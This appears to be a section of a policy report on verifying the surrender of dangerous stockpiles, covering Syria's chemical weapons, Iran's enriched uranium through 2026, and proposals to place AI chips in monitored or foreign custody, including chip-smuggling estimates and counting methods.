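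Syria was also slow to destroy its production facilities. The Council had set a final deadline of 15 March 2014, but the work was still unfinished in December 2015. The OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 27 facilities that Syria had declared.

### The chemicals Syria did not declare

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 have been destroyed. Together with the custody records, this is good evidence that Syria handed over what it said it would, but it does not show that Syria's declaration was complete. On the day the last ship left, Üzümcü said, "We cannot say that all chemical weapons have left Syria."

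According to the Anchorage Daily News, Üzümcü said that Western intelligence estimates of the stockpile were very similar to the 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared. That made it less likely that Syria had hidden a large amount, such as another 1,000 tonnes, but such estimates are too rough to rule out a small hidden stock. Even 1% of the declared amount would be 13 tonnes, enough for many attacks.

The OPCW Council's decision of September 2013 gave inspectors looking for such a stock an immediate and unfettered right to inspect any site in Syria, but they still had to know where to look and be able to get there safely. Getting the declared chemicals out also took priority over questioning the declaration. OPCW staff had helped Syria prepare the declaration in October 2013, but the team that would investigate its gaps first visited in April 2014, when most of the chemicals had left. Trapp accepts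 that the team should ideally have started at the beginning.

This order made sense in a war, since known chemicals in a depot were a more urgent danger than possible ones elsewhere. It also left the hardest questions until after Syria had met the demand backed by the threat of force. The government later refused entry to one of the team's lead experts. Arias (2024), Üzümcü's successor, describes the government's approach as dismissive in his *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*. Some of the gaps concerned weapons that Syria had declared but whose fate nobody could verify, so the declaration was unreliable even about some of the items it listed.

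Removal did little to prevent chlorine attacks. Reports of such attacks on rebel-held areas appeared while the ships were still collecting the declared chemicals. Using chlorine as a weapon violates the Convention, but it is an ordinary industrial chemical, and Üzümcü explained that states do not have to declare it. Syria could therefore have declared everything required, had it all removed, and still been able to carry out chlorine attacks.

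Sarin was much stronger evidence of a hidden stock or new production. Syrian forces used it at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after the last declared DF had left. "Chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed," Arias told the Council in December 2024, days after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. With the new government's help, inspectors went to undeclared sites in May 2026 and found rockets, aerial bombs and sarin ingredients. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* counts more than 70 rockets and bombs. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that they included bombs of the types used in the 2017 attacks and rockets like those fired at Ghouta. The rockets suggest that Syria had hidden at least some weapons designed before the 2013 agreement, though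 it could have made these ones later.

Inspectors questioned Assad's officials for more than a decade, but the weapons themselves surfaced only after the government changed. The list is still incomplete. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported another find, of equipment that inspectors believe Syria used to make or deploy chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that his country will ever be able to make a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

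The removal was still worth doing. It took away more than 500 tonnes of DF, from which Syria could have made far more sarin than it is known to have used afterwards. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argued in June 2014 that the removal had protected Syrians far better than cruise missile strikes would have. He was probably right, because strikes could have scattered or missed the chemicals and would have left no inventory. But Syria still had chemical weapons after the last ship left, though some people took the ship's departure as proof that none remained.

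The new government has not needed to ship its finds abroad. In October 2025 the OPCW's Council approved faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, and in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs in Syria. This is much easier than it would have been in 2013 because there are few bombs and the government is cooperating. But material left in place can still go missing. In early 2026 Syria's army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about.

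## Iran's enriched uranium, 2015 to 2026

Syria kept part of its stockpile by hiding it. Iran gave up almost all its enriched uranium in 2015 under close inspection, but kept the centrifuges that had enriched it and later used them to build a far more dangerous stockpile. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants, and the IAEA lost track of the uranium. Governments spent much of 2026 arguing about how to remove it, though they didn't know how much there was.

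### The exchange with Russia

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. About two-thirds of the compound's weight is uranium, so the cap came to 202.8 kilograms of uranium, containing about 7.4 kilograms of U-235, compared with 25 kilograms in a significant quantity of HEU.

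Iran had to dilute any excess enriched uranium to the level of natural uranium or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. NEI Magazine, a trade journal, reported that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, preferred an exchange and called dilution "irrational" after all the effort of enrichment. AKIpress' *Iran, U.S. seek deal to send enriched uranium to Kazakhstan* (2015) relayed a report that Kazakhstan might take part of the stock, but the uranium went to Russia.

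US Secretary of State John Kerry announced in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (2015) that a ship had left for Russia on 28 December with over 25,000 pounds (11.3 tonnes) of low-enriched material. The Barents Observer's *Here comes Iran's low-enriched uranium* identifies the ship as the *Mikhail Dudin*, bound for St Petersburg. *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* (Clark, 2015) cites a lower Iranian figure of 8.5 tonnes. The Iranian figure may count only the uranium itself, since 11.3 tonnes of mixed uranium compounds could easily contain about 8.5 tonnes of uranium.

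Iran said it had received 200 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium concentrate) in return. Kazakhstan supplied 60 tonnes, which implies that the other 140 came from Russia. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway assists in the implementation of the agreement on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2015) puts Norway's payment for the Kazakh uranium and its transport at about $6 million. Norwegian radiation experts also checked the transport.

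The yellowcake contained more than a tonne of U-235, probably over twice as much as the uranium Iran sent away. Iran gave up the enrichment work its centrifuges had done. About seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are U-235. If a plant could keep all seven and remove only U-238, it would have about 190 atoms left at 3.67% enrichment, 35 at 20%, 12 at 60% and eight at 90%. Real plants lose some U-235 as waste, but they too remove most of the U-238 in the early stages, so a stock of reactor-grade uranium is a long head start towards a bomb.

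This is why the shipment lengthened Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Kerry said the shipment alone had more than tripled it from two or three months. Removing centrifuges from the enrichment halls would extend it to at least a year.

### How the IAEA confirmed the removal

IAEA inspectors could check the uranium remaining in Iran directly, so the agency did not have to calculate it from the weight of the cargo. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reported that on 16 January 2016 Iran had no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. The United States and its partners lifted their nuclear sanctions the same day.

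The deal also covered hidden stock and new production. Iran gave inspectors wider access and let them track uranium from the ore stage onwards. It could have no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model installed at Natanz, its main enrichment site. It listed all its centrifuge rotor tubes, and the IAEA counted and numbered them. These measures made the removal much stronger evidence than a shipment alone would have been.

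Even so, the accounting took time. In September 2016 the IAEA was still discussing with Iran how much enriched uranium was stuck in the pipes of a plant at Isfahan. The IAEA considered Iran's estimate too high. An overestimate is a problem because some of the uranium counted as being in the pipes could be somewhere else.

Iran moved its surplus centrifuges into a storage hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. This was sealing in place rather than outside custody, so the machines would still be in Iran if the deal collapsed.

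### Rebuilding the stock after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them.

The IAEA continued to estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Punja, in *IAEA estimates Iran's enriched uranium stockpile despite challenges*, reports that it had reached 3,241 kilograms by May 2021, when Iran was already enriching some uranium to 60%. The Media Line's *Iran’s Enriched Uranium Stockpile Surpasses Accord Limits, UN Watchdog Reports* gives the figures for 2023. Norman (2025), in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks*, and The Independent (2025) give those for 2025.

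| Date | All enriched uranium, kg | Enriched up to 60%, kg | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 202.8 at most | None | IAEA |
| May 2021 | 3,241 | Production just begun | Punja |
| May 2023 | 4,744.5 | 114.1 | The Media Line |
| May 2024 | – | 142.1 | Reuters |
| February 2025 | – | 274.8 | Norman |
| May 2025 | 9,247.6 | 408.6 | Norman, The Independent |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,874.9 | 440.9 | The Independent |

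By June 2025 Iran had nearly 49 times as much enriched uranium as the 2015 deal allowed. The stock weighed roughly as much as what the *Mikhail Dudin* had carried away, but it was much more dangerous because part of it was close to weapons grade. That part, 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, contained up to 265 kilograms of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Between February and May 2025, Iran added 60% material at about one significant quantity a month.

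The 2015 removal was still useful because it kept Iran much further from a bomb for several years. Without it, Iran would have started its later expansion with 11 tonnes of enriched uranium already in hand. But the removal could delay a new stockpile only while Iran left most of its centrifuges idle. The same problem would arise if a country shipped out its AI chips but kept a factory that made them.

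Shipping the centrifuges abroad, as Libya had done, would have delayed Iran longer, but not indefinitely, because Iran, unlike Libya, made its own.

Monitoring weakened as the stock grew. In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) listed the checks from the 2015 deal that it could no longer carry out, including monitoring stored centrifuges and visiting the enrichment plants daily on request. Inspectors still visited those plants and could estimate their output of enriched uranium, but they knew much less about how many centrifuges Iran had elsewhere.

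### How the IAEA lost track of the uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. Murphy (2026) reports in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a nuclear weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

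The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began, though the figure is less exact than the decimal suggests. The agency calculated the last 32.3 kilograms, which Iran had added since the May report, from information Iran provided, its own checks between 17 May and 12 June, and how the plants had been running.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June because of the danger. In September, it and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran took no steps to carry it out. Iran formally ended the agreement after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing it in November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

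In February 2026, Iran told the agency in a letter that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran had some grounds for saying this, since the usual inspection rules assume intact buildings and safe roads, and it feared further attacks. On 28 February, weeks after the letter, the United States and Israel began a second and much longer war against Iran. But Iran's objection does not explain why it also failed to report where the uranium was.

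Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge". While seals, cameras and regular visits cover a cylinder of uranium, an inspector can rely on an earlier measurement. If coverage lapses, that measurement shows only what was in the cylinder at the time, and the inspector has to find the cylinder and measure its contents again.

More than a year after the bombing, the IAEA still could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, or confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching. These findings are from the agency's report of 1 September 2026, as summarised in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iranian officials have said that the damage to the plants stopped enrichment. Inspections continued at the Bushehr power reactor, so the break with the IAEA was not complete.

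Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. The plant may never have operated, but if it survived with working centrifuges, Iran could have been adding to its stock or enriching existing material further.

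### Weighing a shipment against an unknown total

All this would make a removal much harder to interpret now than in 2015. A custodian could weigh every cylinder it received and measure the enrichment with high accuracy, but nobody could say what fraction of Iran's uranium those cylinders held.

If Iran handed over 380 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, that would be 60.9 kilograms less than the IAEA's estimate. The missing material would contain about 37 kilograms of U-235, or one and a half significant quantities. Bombs might have burst some of the cylinders, rubble might still cover them, the estimate might be wrong, or Iran might have kept some of the uranium. The custodian could not tell which by weighing what it received.

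A shipment of exactly 440.9 kilograms would be more reassuring, but it would show only that Iran had handed over as much as the IAEA thought it had on one day in June 2025. Iran could have enriched more since then from the other 9,434 kilograms, which were at lower levels of enrichment.

The custodian would also have to compare the amount of U-235 rather than the total weight of uranium. If Iran had enriched all its 60% material to 90% with almost no losses, 440.9 kilograms would have become about 294. The shipment would weigh a third less than expected, although it contained nearly all the U-235.

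Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by reconstructing the history of the stock, as they did in South Africa. It would help that the IAEA had visited Iran's declared enrichment plants until the day before the attack. If Iran could produce the same cylinders with matching numbers and intact seals, much of the work might go quickly. Uranium scattered through a collapsed hall would be much harder to measure. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, Furlong reports that former officials think success would depend on how much access inspectors received.

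It would probably be a mistake to delay a shipment until inspectors had established the total amount of uranium, although that would be the ideal order. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kilograms make one significant quantity, so removing 380 kilograms would take away nine of them even if the fate of the rest remained unclear. The danger is that governments would then treat the problem as solved, as some did after the last chemicals left Syria.

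### The removal proposals of 2026

A ceasefire on 8 April stopped most of the fighting, and Pakistan mediated talks to end the war. Governments and the press discussed several ways to deal with the uranium.

| Proposal | Who raised or backed it | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|
| American help to secure and destroy the stock | US Vice President JD Vance, with US military planning behind it | No public acceptance of American custody |
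| Transfer to Russia | Often discussed, following the 2015 exchange | Refused, and informed Moscow |
| Storage at the Ulba plant | Kazakhstan | Refused transfer to any country |
| Dilution inside Iran | US officials, as the minimum in a draft agreement | Agreed, according to the US officials, but later put off nuclear talks until the war ends |

The American plans called for US help inside Iran. CBS News' *U.S. military making plans to secure Iran's nuclear materials* (2026) reported on 12 June that military planners had discussed using US forces to secure the materials if the two governments reached a deal. Three days later, according to Kasyanov's *Вэнс сообщил о помощи США Ирану в уничтожении обогащенного урана* (2026), Vance said that the United States and the IAEA would help Iran destroy its highly enriched uranium and that inspectors would be allowed back. He presumably used "destroy"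 to mean dilute.

On 17 June, US officials read the draft memorandum to journalists. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides still had to agree on how to handle the stock, according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). The memorandum therefore left practical questions for later, including who would measure the uranium and whether any would leave the country.

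Kazakhstan offered to store the stock at Ulba, the plant that had given up its own uranium in Project Sapphire. RFE/RL presents this as a way to make a peace deal easier. Kazakhstan had supplied part of the yellowcake in 2015, had no nuclear weapons, and already hosted the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium at Ulba, all of which counted in its favour. Storage might also suit Iran better than a sale if Iran remained the owner and could ask for the uranium back under agreed conditions. But easy recovery would make the removal less reassuring to others, a problem that international plutonium storage had also faced.

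In early June, the Saudi-owned network Al Arabiya reported that Iran had told Pakistan it would transfer part of its enriched uranium to a third country. Xinhua's *Iran dismisses uranium transfer claim* (2026) quotes a denial from Iran's Fars news agency, whose source said the talks were not yet dealing with nuclear issues.

Iran's public refusals became firmer in the autumn. Sputnik's *Iran Says Not Discussing Removal of Highly Enriched Uranium to Third Countries* (2026) reports that on 2 November a journalist asked Esmaeil Baghaei, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether Iran was ready to send the uranium to third countries, and he answered "No". Three days later, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, met President Putin in Moscow. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) then quoted Rezaei as saying that Iran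 "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material". He said Iran had told Russia this. By early December, Iran and Russia had announced no agreement on removing the uranium.

On 5 October Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Xinhua's *万斯：伊朗须“实质性”削减铀浓缩能力才能结束战事* (2026) adds that he wanted actual cuts rather than assurances about future ones. That was a sensible demand after the experience of 2015, though Murphy notes that exactly what Vance meant was unclear. A reduction would also be hard to verify. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, points out that the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enrichment capacity as well as its uranium, so if Iran surrendered 1,000 centrifuges, nobody outside the country could say whether that was most of them.

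### What dilution would leave in Iran

Dilution might be easier for Iran to accept because the uranium would stay in the country. The security gained would depend on how far Iran diluted it.

A plant has to mix about two kilograms of natural uranium into each kilogram of 60% enriched uranium to bring it down to 20%, and about 19 kilograms to bring it down to 3.67%. At 3.67%, the whole 440.9 kilograms would become roughly 8.8 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, more than 40 times the limit in the 2015 deal. Iran would still have to dilute it much further or send most of it abroad to return to that limit.

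Diluting the stock to just below 20% would make it low-enriched uranium but reverse little of the enrichment work. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms, a plant starting at 20% must remove only 27 more U-238 atoms to reach 90%, compared with about 180 for a plant starting at 3.67%. A clause that required dilution without specifying a level could therefore leave most of the enrichment work in place.

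Inspectors could watch the dilution and measure the uranium that went in, but like a foreign custodian, they would have difficulty knowing whether Iran had brought all its uranium to the plant. If Iran had working centrifuges, it could also enrich the diluted uranium again. Removal abroad would prevent this for the uranium that left.

### Why Iran refuses

Rezaei has justified keeping the uranium by saying that Iran planned to use it as fuel for nuclear ships and submarines that it was designing (Tserkovny, 2026, *Иран не согласится на вывоз обогащенного урана за рубеж*). Some navies use highly enriched fuel, but ships that are still being designed do not need it yet. Standard safeguards agreements also let a state withdraw material from normal inspection for use in naval reactors. For both reasons, other governments are unlikely to find his explanation reassuring.

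Bargaining power is probably a more important reason, though Iranian officials rarely say so directly. The war has damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and the United States has blockaded its ports. Washington badly wants the uranium, which makes it one of Iran's few remaining sources of leverage, along with its ability to obstruct shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Sputnik reports that Iran will not discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade have ended.

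Iran could give up enriched uranium more easily in 2015. It kept thousands of centrifuges and received natural uranium to enrich, so it could replace what it had sold. Now that its enrichment plants are wrecked, it might need years to replace the 60% stock. Removing the uranium would therefore improve other countries' security more than it did in 2015, but Iran would also lose much more.

The June memorandum, as US officials described it, would have made the exchange uneven, because a president can withdraw a sanctions waiver in a day, while Iran could not easily recover uranium it had shipped away or diluted. The United States had already restored sanctions once, even though Iran had sent out its stock in 2015 and passed the IAEA's inspections. Libya's fate gave Iranian leaders another reason to doubt that a government is safer after it disarms.

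Iran also has good reason to distrust some of the possible custodians. The United States has bombed it twice, both times after negotiations over the nuclear programme, and few governments would willingly let armed forces that had attacked them collect their most valuable nuclear material. Some Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of helping to prepare the ground for the attacks, but inspectors are harder to exclude because the other side could not check an agreement without them.

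Iran's refusal to send any uranium even to Russia suggests that it objects mainly to losing the material, whoever would hold it. Russia took uranium from Iran in 2015, has friendly relations with Iran and did not join the attacks, so distrust of the custodian cannot be the whole explanation.

Other governments have their own reasons to be suspicious of Iran. It enriched uranium well beyond what its power reactors require, and the IAEA believes it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. For more than a year, it has also not accounted for material that would be enough for ten bombs. The refusal is weak evidence of whether Iran intends to build one, because a government that wanted a weapon and a government that wanted a better deal would both have reason to refuse.

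A staged exchange might overcome some of the distrust. Iran could send out part of the uranium, receive part of the sanctions relief, and continue only if the United States kept its side. Libya's disarmament worked in roughly this way, but Libya let in inspectors at the start, who then had an inventory to check each shipment against. Iran would need to do the same before the last stage, or the United States would have no way of knowing whether any uranium remained.

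## Moving AI chips into outside custody

No government has handed its AI chips to an outside custodian, but two detailed proposals describe something close to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on AI much smarter than humans. *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI down together. MIRI's draft would leave most chips in their owners' countries under inspection. Plan A would move nearly all American data centres to Mongolia and nearly all Chinese ones to Canada.

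### How chips compare with uranium

As with uranium, inspectors can count chips, each can be in only one place at a time, and few firms make them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten of the scenario he partly wrote, lists example designers (Nvidia and Huawei) and manufacturers (TSMC, Intel and SMIC).

Unlike uranium, chips lose their value within years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a custodian could return a drum after a decade with its contents almost unchanged. One commenter on Plan A thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and newer models make them obsolete anyway. In mid-2025 an H100 cost about $31,000. If its value fell evenly to zero over five years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would lose about $1.7 million a day, even with the power off.

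Owners also lose income as soon as they give up working chips, whereas Kazakhstan's uranium had sat unused for years before the Americans took it. That loss helps explain why both proposals would keep most chips running.

AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling to run. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with five to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and many existing buildings may not suit the cooling AI chips require. A thief with a truckload of chips therefore could not do much with them at first. But a custodian who wanted to keep the chips running would need a building with enough power and cooling, not just a guarded warehouse.

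The most important difference between chips and uranium is that people can use chips remotely. Kazakhstan could do nothing with its uranium once it was in Tennessee, but a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia, and American export rules generally allow this. Shipping chips abroad therefore doesn't amount to relinquishment unless the custodian also switches them off or controls what they run.

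### Gathering chips under MIRI's Article V

Article V of MIRI's draft would bring the vast majority of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. According to notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, countries would ban any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside such a facility, then look for the chips they didn't already know about.

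Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are, and could locate any others of that size within days or weeks. Domestic authorities would search for the smaller ones. They could require owners to report their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and have the police pursue suspected smugglers. Inspectors from a new international agency would oversee the search.

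Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Moving the chips could take longer than finding them, because the receiving centres might have to expand first. Inspectors would have continuous physical access and would check that the chips were either off or doing permitted work, such as running old models. If a country kept violating the agreement, others would know where its chips were and could destroy them.

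Most of the chips moved would thus go from small sites to large ones in the same country. This is closer to sealing uranium in place than to removing it.

MIRI chose the 16-chip limit by working out how long a hidden group of chips would take to train a dangerous model. The draft requires approval for training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total and bans those that use more than 10²⁴. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days, and 500,000 would need 34 minutes if they could work together just as efficiently.

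Another option in the notes is a staged version, in which countries would bring in every centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and every one with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give anyone with a smaller centre more time to hide it.

Under Article V, each government searches its own territory. That should work reasonably well if a company is hiding chips from its government, but it fails if the government is hiding them from everyone else. According to the notes, overseeing the search may not be enough in that case. The fallback is foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a suspicious site.

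### Relocating chips under Plan A

Plan A assumes that each government will cheat if it can. The United States and China would first take joint control of new chips. They would order designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. Next they would locate all existing chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide, and investigators could trace most of the remaining chips through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC.

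The two governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take one to two years to prepare. That estimate is optimistic but not outlandish. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that inspectors could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, if governments made a serious effort.

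Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training and running models at the whitesites, under a capability limit that both governments would raise together. Plan A would therefore restrict how owners use their chips without taking the chips away.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scenario, explains why the location matters. American chips in Mongolia would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips in Canada would need such messages from the United States. If either government caught the other breaking the deal, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres holding the other's chips. Mongolia borders China and Canada borders the United States, so each government could reach its rival's chips more easily than the rival could defend them.

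The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the situation described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI.

The arrangement addresses Baruch's worry in 1946 that a country might seize an international plant on its own soil. Even if American soldiers recovered the chips from Mongolia, the chips would stop working unless engineers could disable the locks.

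### The 1.5% that Plan A would not find

The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten describes this figure inconsistently, first as a share of all existing chips and later as the minimum share of China's chips that would be in whitesites. The difference is large because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

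| If the 98.5% refers to | Total, H100-equivalents | Missing 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI chips | 200 million | 3 million |
| Chips used for AI research and development | 100 million | 1.5 million |
| China's chips, if its share is about 9%, as in 2025 | 18 million | 270,000 |

The missing 1.5% is most likely a share of the world total. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents) without giving the United States clear evidence. The 1.5% is therefore close to the worst case the forecasters consider plausible.

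The story itself assumes a much smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total. At mid-2025 prices, that many chips would cost about $16 billion.

One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence when the leading companies were only a year away from it at the time of the deal. The authors replied that progress depends heavily on computing power. The companies would have had about 100 million H100-equivalents for research, 200 times as many as the covert project. The project could copy any better training methods the companies published, so Plan A tries to make progress come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

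This makes Plan A much more tolerant of hidden chips than MIRI's draft. MIRI's ban would bar everyone from advancing, so a secret project with 500,000 chips could gradually overtake the rest of the world. Under Plan A, legal projects would keep improving and should stay ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that such a project would not be worth attempting.

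A reader objected that China would gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the Americans down. But the deal would slow China's legal projects too, and if the United States discovered the secret project, China could lose its data centres in Canada. The objection is stronger if a government already expects to lose the race.

### Smuggled chips and what outsiders already don't know

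Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how hard it would be to locate 98.5% of the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

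Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%.

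Selling these chips is legal in China, so they are not necessarily hidden, and the Chinese government could probably find and declare many of them. But other governments would have no reliable total to compare with that declaration.

Suppose China had agreed at the end of 2025 to send all its AI chips abroad, and had declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents. About 1.2 million of these would be chips it had made or bought legally, and the other 300,000 would match public allegations of smuggling. The custodian counts the shipment and confirms that all the declared chips have arrived. If there is no new production, then by the accounting identity China's remaining stock is just the hidden stock, which depends on how much smuggling there really was.

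| Chips actually smuggled, H100-equivalents | Hidden stock after the shipment |
|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | None |
| 660,000 (central estimate) | 360,000 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 1.3 million |

The custodian's count would be the same in every row. On the central estimate, China would have kept over two-thirds as many chips as Plan A's covert project has. On the high estimate, it would have kept more than twice as many as that project has.

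Older smuggled chips will matter less as the world's stock grows. By 2029, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be a third of 1% of the scenario's total, and many would be wearing out. But according to Epoch AI's figures, three times as much computing power was smuggled in 2025 as in 2024, so the uncertainty may also grow.

### How inspectors would count the chips

Sales records are the natural place to start checking a declaration, because they come from someone other than the party that made it. Records from uranium producers in Niger helped inspectors check Libya's drums. For AI chips, TSMC knows how many advanced chips it has made, and Nvidia knows who bought its products.

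Chips become harder to trace when buyers resell them or conceal who will use them. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China. Small purchases are also easy to miss. C4ADS, an American group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These orders often covered many other products and suppliers, which made them harder for American regulators to notice.

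Comparing sales with the chips found in data centres can show how many are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's survey of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap, which uranium accounting calls a shipper/receiver difference, was 37% of the total. The comparison does not show where the other roughly 50,000 chips went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

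Serial numbers would make the comparison more exact. With a list from the factory, inspectors could look for particular chips and catch an owner who moved the same ones from site to site ahead of each visit. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample, as with drums of uranium. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre were fakes, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Since a forger can copy a serial number onto a worthless board, inspectors would also want to run test calculations on some of the chips.

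Neither method helps with an undeclared data centre, but its electricity use might reveal it. Majkut, McGeady and colleagues estimate in *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* that data centres will need 80 to 160 million more H100-equivalents by 2030 and 40 to 90 gigawatts to run them, or slightly over 500 watts each. The table shows how much power different groups of chips would draw at 500 watts per H100-equivalent and how easily MIRI thinks investigators could find them.

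| Size, H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 megawatts | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 5 megawatts | Probably within reach of intelligence agencies |
| 1,000 | 500 kilowatts | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Under 50 kilowatts | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 8 kilowatts | Likely to be challenging |

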